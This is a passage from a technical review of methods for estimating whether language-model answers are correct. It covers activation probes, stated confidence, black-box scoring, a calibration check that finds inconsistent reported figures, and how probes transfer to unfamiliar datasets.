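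A difference of this size is hard to establish in a small study. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, made the same kind of comparison on physics problems with irrelevant details, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Their probe predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the correct answer would fall sharply when the irrelevant number changed, rather than whether the model's answer was correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.760, and a classifier trained on token entropy with the same labels reached 0.727. With only 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.033 ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the two were statistically indistinguishable.

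Mishra and colleagues recommend this comparison as the standard for probes because it shows whether access to activations is worth the effort. Their probe had a much larger lead, 0.11, over a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt.

### Three worked answers

LLaMA2-7B answered "Paper Lace" when asked who had a number-one hit in the 1970s with "Billy, Don't Be a Hero". The white-box version gave this wrong answer a score of 0.83 and the reference answer, "Bo Donaldson & The Heywoods", a score of 0.31. The grey-box version scored them 0.82 and 0.21. Both versions ranked the model's own answer above the reference, so using the activations did not correct the ranking.

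Liu and colleagues present this as a confidently wrong answer, since the American band's recording topped the charts. But Paper Lace's recording also reached number one in Britain in 1974, and the question doesn't name a country. So the answer may well have been mislabeled as wrong and deserve its high score. "Rising Damp", the wrong sitcom that the white-box version scored at 0.86, is a clearer example of an error the probe missed.

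The probe did better on a question about which musical features the song "A Secretary Is Not a Toy". It gave LLaMA2's wrong answer, "The Pajama Game", a score of 0.14 and the correct title, "How to Succeed in Business Without Really Trying", 0.33. A system that withheld answers scoring below 0.5 would have rejected both. Capitalizing "In" lowered the correct title's score from 0.33 to 0.22.

In the third example, the question was who played Sandy Richardson in the British series "Crossroads". The probe gave every candidate answer a score of 0.08 or 0.09, including the correct one, Roger Tonge. If the language model doesn't know the answer, the probe can flag whatever the model produces as unreliable but can't pick out the right name.

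### Stated confidence

Verbalized confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 in all twelve cases, which is close to guessing. However, Tian and colleagues designed the technique for chat models tuned with human feedback. Liu and colleagues do not state whether their models were tuned this way, but the plain model names and the solved examples in the prompts suggest they were base models.

In the six worked examples that Liu and colleagues print, the stated confidence is 0 for all three of LLaMA2's answers and 1 for all three of Gemma's, though all six answers count as wrong. This suggests a further problem, because a score that hardly varies within a model can't rank that model's answers. The 2024 comparison is therefore a weak test of what verbalized confidence can do.

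In newer comparisons, other signals still mostly outperform verbalized confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the verbalized confidence of four models had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a calibrated confidence measure. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on the activations of open models outperformed verbalized confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 on recall and logical reasoning, and by less on mathematics.

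Results for commercial models can be better. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.751 for a Gemini model on MedQA, a set of medical questions. Across six model-dataset pairs, stated confidence tended to be more useful where the model was more accurate, though six cases are too few to establish a trend.

The results also depend on the prompt and the measurement method. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt, and that most benchmarks use a single wording. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) showed that the measurement method can determine whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even for identical answers. A single AUROC for stated confidence is therefore little evidence of how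 well the technique works in general.

Researchers can also combine asking a model for its confidence with training on graded answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know* that prompting alone does not produce good calibration. They found that retraining a model on a thousand graded answers was enough to outperform their baselines.

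### Scoring a model from outside

To test the black-box version, Liu and colleagues treated their open models as closed. They took features from Gemma-7B for answers by LLaMA2 and LLaMA3, and from LLaMA2-7B for Gemma's answers. This version beat the best unsupervised score in nine of twelve cases. All three losses were on LLaMA3's answers: 0.843 against 0.853 on TriviaQA, 0.700 against 0.729 on WMT-14, and 0.766 against 0.791 on MMLU.

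Several of those baselines need the target model's token probabilities, which may not be available for a closed model. The black-box version won all twelve comparisons with semantic entropy and stated confidence, which Liu and colleagues count as black-box baselines.

For LLaMA2's answers, the estimator using Gemma's features beat the white-box version, which uses LLaMA2's own, on all four tasks (for example, 0.925 to 0.897 on TriviaQA). Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma may encode better information about whether those answers are right. This explanation fits most of the results, but not those for Gemma's translations, where LLaMA2's features did slightly better than Gemma's own (0.863 to 0.855).

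Other groups have since scored the answers of commercial models. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on features obtained by querying a model, without activations from a tool model. The method worked for GPT-4 and open models, and an estimator trained on one model's answers also worked for other models on the same dataset.

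Xie, Lesperance and Taylor (2026), in *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning*, built directly on the 2024 method. In their system, GPT-4o identifies insects and other arthropods from image descriptions, working from class down through order, family and genus to species and stopping when its answer is too uncertain. An open tool model supplies the features, and a small neural network replaces the 2024 random forest. With all ranks pooled, the best design for each tool model reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o's average token probability.

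Much of that gain may come from telling easy ranks from hard ones. GPT-4o was right about the class 97% of the time but about the genus only 45% of the time. A score based on rank alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78, calculated from the accuracies and numbers of attempts that Xie and colleagues report from before they removed invalid samples. When they computed the AUROC within each rank and averaged the results, the supervised scores fell below the baseline's 0.621. One of their designs reached only 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the tool model. Such a score can still help when a single threshold is used for all ranks, but it helps little in deciding which of two genus identifications to trust.

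### Calibration

Liu and colleagues also claim that better uncertainty estimation leads to better calibration. To test this, they adjusted every method's scores with histogram binning, which divides the scores into 20 equal ranges and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its range. They reported expected calibration error, log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the correctness label. Lower values are better for all three measures.

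In the October version of the paper, the white-box method beats the best baseline on log loss in eight of nine cases, on calibration error in one, and on the Brier score in none. Seven of its nine Brier scores are worse than 0.25, the result of always giving a score of 0.5.

These numbers are inconsistent with each other. Suppose a method gives probability $q$ to what turns out to be the case, whether the answer is right or wrong. Its log loss on that answer is $-\ln q$, and its Brier score is $(1-q)^2$. For every $q$ between 0 and 1,

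$$(1-q)^2\le 0.408\,(-\ln q)$$

For a single answer, the ratio of Brier score to log loss is highest, at about 0.407, when the probability $q$ assigned to the actual outcome is about 0.285. The same limit therefore holds for averages over answers. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the white-box log loss of 0.392 allows a Brier score of at most 0.160, but the reported value is 0.282. All nine white-box results exceed the limit, as do many of the baselines.

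Some researchers add up the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", which doubles both the Brier score and the limit that log loss sets on it. Even then, the black-box log loss of 0.338 and Brier score of 0.334 for LLaMA2 on TriviaQA can't come from the same predictions. The table also gives stated confidence an average log loss of 8 to 21. That requires near-certain predictions that are often wrong, which binning should largely prevent. The eight wins on log loss are therefore not dependable evidence.

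The April version of the paper has a smaller table, covering two models, in which every pair of values is within the limit. The white-box method beats the best baseline on both log loss and the Brier score in all six cases, but both measures reward ranking as well as calibration. On expected calibration error, which doesn't reward ranking, it beats the best baseline in only one of the six.

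## Transfer to other datasets and tasks, from the first test to 2026

The gains described so far come from probes that Liu and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. A deployed system also receives other kinds of questions, for which the developer may have no graded answers. If the probe no longer outperforms untrained scores on those questions, grading answers to train it was hardly worth the effort.

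### The first test

Liu and colleagues tested transfer in two ways. They divided the 57 MMLU subjects into a group of 40 and a group of 17, each with about 600 test questions, and used a probe trained on one group to score answers from the other. They also trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on CoQA, and vice versa. The table gives the AUROC of the white-box version, which uses activations and probabilities.

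| Test questions | Model | Trained on the same data | Trained on the other data | Best unsupervised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 40 subjects | Gemma-7B | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, 40 subjects | LLaMA2-7B | 0.751 | 0.726 | 0.719 |
| MMLU, 40 subjects | LLaMA3-8B | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.799 |
| MMLU, 17 subjects | Gemma-7B | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.721 |
| MMLU, 17 subjects | LLaMA2-7B | 0.692 | 0.685 | 0.679 |
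| MMLU, 17 subjects | LLaMA3-8B | 0.818 | 0.794 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.897 | 0.881 | 0.773 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| CoQA | Gemma-7B | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| CoQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.603 |
| CoQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.716 |

When transferred between groups of MMLU subjects, the white-box version loses at most 0.025 and stays ahead of the best unsupervised score in all six cases, though only just for LLaMA2. It loses 0.011 to 0.044 between TriviaQA and CoQA. This removes most of the lead for Gemma and LLaMA3, leaving between −0.001 and 0.010, which is within the sampling error for 2,000 answers. LLaMA2 keeps leads of 0.108 and 0.161, but its baseline scores were suspiciously weak.

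In their abstract, Liu and colleagues call the method's transferability "robust". That is true of the AUROC, which falls only a little, but not of the method's advantage over scores that need no training, which is a developer's reason for using it. They acknowledge that activations make a probe more prone to such drops, but argue that the benefits outweigh this. On the swapped question sets, the white-box version was never worse than the grey-box version, which uses only probabilities, but for Gemma and LLaMA3 its lead shrank from 0.013–0.032 to at most 0.011. The black-box version, which takes its features from another model, fell behind semantic entropy on TriviaQA for both Gemma and LLaMA3.

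The swap was also a fairly mild test, because both datasets contain short-answer questions graded by the same word-overlap rule. A probe that had learned a quirk of that rule could still benefit from it on the second dataset. For larger shifts, the paper suggests retraining or recalibrating the probe on the new data, which again requires graded answers.

### Transfer with activations alone

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, built on the same random forest but initially left out the probability features. Their six datasets test factual recall, reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning. On LLaMA2-7B's answers to TriviaQA, a forest trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.796. One trained on SQuAD, which asks about a supplied passage, reached 0.669, and one trained on the commonsense dataset Winogrande reached 0.565, not far above guessing.

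They then added four features, the average and maximum of the answer's token entropy and negative log probability. The SQuAD forest's score rose to 0.782 and the Winogrande forest's to 0.634. The added features improved all 18 transfer results on short answers across both models they tested, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. The original white-box method already includes such features, and the low scores of the activation-only forests suggest that its probability features account for much of the transfer it achieved. Because those forests lack these features, their scores do not measure how well the original method transfers.

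Ha and Vo do not report how well the four features perform without activations. In the 2024 experiments, the best single score of this type reached 0.773 for LLaMA2 on TriviaQA. This is close to Ha and Vo's 0.782, so the transferred activations may have contributed very little, although the two studies marked answers differently.

On multiple-choice questions, the added features improved all nine transfer results for Mistral but only five of nine for LLaMA2. All four failures involved SWAG, a dataset about how an everyday scene continues. Ha and Vo attribute such failures to forests that give the probability features too little weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the four cases the forest was trained on MMLU, RACE (a reading-comprehension test) or both, and the probability features ranked highest on each of these datasets. LLaMA2's answer probabilities may carry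 little information about correctness on SWAG.

Transfer worked better between factual recall and reading comprehension than between either of them and commonsense reasoning. TriviaQA tests factual recall and CoQA tests reading comprehension, which is another reason to regard the 2024 swap between them as an easy case.

### Five degrees of shift

The widest test so far is ProbeDrift, which Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained over 2,000 probes on 1,800 answers each. The training data came from five settings, ranging from the test dataset itself to a single dataset from a different task.

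Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. A system rejects answers one by one, starting with the least trusted, and after each rejection records the average correctness of the answers that remain. The area under the resulting curve is $A$, and the ratio compares it with the areas for random rejection and for a perfect ranking:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

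The ratio is 1 when the uncertainty score ranks the answers perfectly, 0 on average when it ranks them at random, and negative when the better answers tend to be rejected first. Suppose there are two right and two wrong answers, and the system rejects them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. Starting before any rejection, the fraction of remaining answers that are right is 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. Random rejection gives a mean of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 0.79, so the ratio is about 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, the ratio works with graded marks between 0 and 1.

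The next table shows the ratio for a small neural network of the SAPLMA type, which takes as input the middle-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens. The last row gives sequence probability, the probability the language model assigns to the whole answer. The short answers average about two words and come from TriviaQA, CoQA and the science questions of SciQ. The long answers average about 37 words and come from two sets of news summaries and the medical question set PubMedQA.

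| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Gemma-2-9B, short | Llama-3.1-8B, long | Gemma-2-9B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
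| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the probe performs well below sequence probability when it is trained on a different dataset. For Gemma, it performs worse even when trained and tested on the same dataset. Stacey and colleagues also tested ten other trained methods. Only one beat sequence probability on new short-answer data, and only in one setting for one model (0.59 to 0.57).

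The fall isn't steady from one setting to the next. For short answers, training on MedQUAD, a single dataset from the same task, was worse than training on summaries. MedQUAD's medical questions differ greatly in subject from most of the test questions. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in answer length, subject and difficulty at once. Most of the figures come from a single training run. In a check with five runs, the average for several datasets from a different task was 0.22, against 0.30 for the single run, so the main results may somewhat overstate the probe's performance.

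Sequence probability is also useless on long answers. A probe does clearly better on them when it is trained and tested on the same dataset, but it loses almost all of this advantage when tested on a different one.

Part of the failure on long answers depends on the marking method. The table uses AlignScore, a small language model that rates an answer's consistency with the reference. When Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark PubMedQA answers for both training and testing, a probe for Llama reached 0.69 on its own dataset, and 0.31 and 0.46 in two transfer settings. Probes trained on GPT-5's marks but tested against AlignScore scored −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13. The two methods evidently measure different things in a long answer. One of the researchers also compared 50 pairs of summaries by hand. GPT-5's marks matched these preferences more often than AlignScore's did, but the sample is too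 small to show which is better.

### Choices that matter only after a shift

Several design choices, including which layer to probe, matter little on familiar data but a lot on other data. For Llama's short answers, probes on the last layer scored 0.54 on the dataset they were trained on, only 0.09 less than probes on the middle layer. When the probes were trained on several datasets from a different task, those on the last layer scored −0.14 and those on the middle layer scored 0.35. Stacey and colleagues also found that middle layers were generally best for transfer in five of the six models they examined. Later layers did better in the sixth, a small Qwen model.

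Averaging activations over the answer instead of taking only its last token had a similar effect. Across the six models, the two options were nearly equal on familiar data (0.59 and 0.57) and equal with nine other training datasets. With training data from a different task, averaging scored 0.20 and the last token 0.08. These results support Liu and colleagues' choice of the middle layer but not their choice of the last token. Their own comparison had found little difference between the last token and the average.

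Stacey and colleagues did not test the random forest. Among the probes they tested, architecture made little difference to transfer, except that some linear probes did worse. A forest trained on the same activations might well transfer similarly. The white-box forest also receives probabilities, which could help it. However, one of the tested methods also adds sequence probability to its other features, and its score for Llama's short answers fell from 0.60 on familiar data to between 0.05 and 0.30 on other data. So a probe given a feature that transfers well may not rely on it.

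### Why transfer fails

Stacey and colleagues show that even linear probes work when trained and tested within each dataset. The activations therefore contain information about correctness, so missing information is not the general reason that probes fail on new datasets. Probes trained on other datasets decode this information incorrectly.

To show this, they reduced Llama's activations to the two dimensions that best predicted correctness in the training data. When the training data came from TriviaQA, better and worse answers to TriviaQA questions lay in partly separate regions. The regions overlapped more when the training data came from nine other datasets, and largely merged when it came from a different task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual correctness on TriviaQA was 0.54 with TriviaQA training data and about 0.27 with each of the other two sets of training data.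 On PubMedQA, the correlation fell from 0.35 to slightly below zero.

A probe trained on dataset $A$ estimates $\mathbb{E}_A[z\mid v]$, the average correctness $z$ of answers with features $v$. On dataset $B$ it should return $\mathbb{E}_B[z\mid v]$, but its training doesn't ensure that the two are equal. Training favors any feature that predicts correctness on the graded answers, even if it doesn't do so on other datasets. For example, an activation that responds to popular topics may predict correctness on trivia questions but not on a reading-comprehension test, where the passage supplies the facts.

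A second possibility is that the new activations lie outside the range the probe was trained on. Ha and Vo plotted the activations from their datasets and found that they clustered by task. A decision tree that learned its thresholds in one cluster could send most answers from another down the same branches and give them nearly the same score. The experiments don't separate this cause from a changed relationship between activations and correctness, and both may contribute.

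### Falling back on untrained scores

Stacey and colleagues propose a remedy that reduces the probe's influence on unfamiliar answers. It measures how far an answer's activations lie from the training data with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the activations vary and how they vary together. If $R$ is the answer's position in the ranking of training distances, from 0 for the nearest to 1 for the farthest, the weight on sequence probability is

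$$w=\min(R+0.5,\;1)$$

and the probe gets the rest. An answer at $R=0.2$ therefore gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe. Beyond the middle of the ranking, the probe has no say.

For Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 with nine other training datasets, compared with 0.57 for sequence probability. In the three harder settings it reduced to sequence probability, so it also scored 0.57. This avoids the harm from applying a probe to data it doesn't suit, but gives no improvement over sequence probability when the shift is large. On long answers, the combination does worse than the probe alone because it falls back on sequence probability, which doesn't work there. Even on familiar data, Gemma's score drops from 0.32 with the probe alone to 0.03 with the combination. The method also converts both scores to ranks within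 the whole test set, so in this form it can't score answers one at a time.

Another option is to improve the untrained score. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) present RAUQ, which combines token probabilities with attention weights. In certain attention heads, the weight on the preceding token tends to drop when the model produces a false statement. RAUQ computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token from its probability $p_i$, this attention weight $a_i$ and the confidence of the token before it:

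$$c_i=\alpha p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Uncertainty about an early token thus carries over to later ones. The method needs no correctness labels and adds less than 1% to the running time.

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with seven supervised methods on Llama-3.1-8B and ten datasets. Their prediction-rejection ratio covers only the rejection of the first half of the answers, so the values are not comparable with those of ProbeDrift. On familiar data, five of the seven supervised methods beat RAUQ's average of 0.432, and the best reached 0.538. When the training data came from all the datasets except the one under test, none averaged more than 0.279. That is lower than both RAUQ and the simplest baseline, plain sequence probability, which averaged 0.368 on the same ten datasets (calculated from their detailed results).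 A supervised method still did best on three of the ten held-out datasets.

### Where transfer succeeds

Other studies report good transfer. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 13 studies since 2024 that had tested probes on unfamiliar data, and in seven of them the proposed method beat all its baselines on average. One of those seven is by Kapoor and colleagues, who retrained whole models on graded answers. No two of the 13 studies used the same combination of test datasets. Seven of the 13 tested only one type of shift, and six had no strong baseline based on token probabilities. Some of the favorable results may therefore come from easier tests or weaker baselines.

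The seven studies may also be correct for the shifts they tested. One of them trained on a mixture of datasets and tested on another. A method from that study was the one that beat sequence probability in ProbeDrift, scoring 0.59 in the same setting. It scored −0.14 when trained on a single dataset from the same task. Stacey and colleagues also retested probes published by Obeso and others, which scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. That retest was not quite fair, because Obeso's probes were built to flag individual false names and details but had to judge whole answers.

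Supervision transfers more reliably when its inputs are confidence scores. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained small classifiers on scores such as token probability, agreement between sampled answers and stated confidence, for two Gemini and two GPT models. They trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same domain, for example two sets of mathematics problems. The classifiers beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Classifiers trained on the test dataset itself beat the transferred ones by at most 0.03 AUROC.

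A plausible reason is that these inputs keep their meaning across datasets. Agreement among sampled answers is usually a good sign in both algebra and geometry, whereas an individual activation has no fixed relation to correctness. However, most of the useful scores require ten extra answers per question. Classifiers limited to token probabilities from a single run beat the best such score in only 11 of 20 cases, and those tests involved no change of dataset. Chauhan and colleagues did not use activations, which the commercial models don't reveal. They also did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, and they warn that the losses there may be substantially larger.
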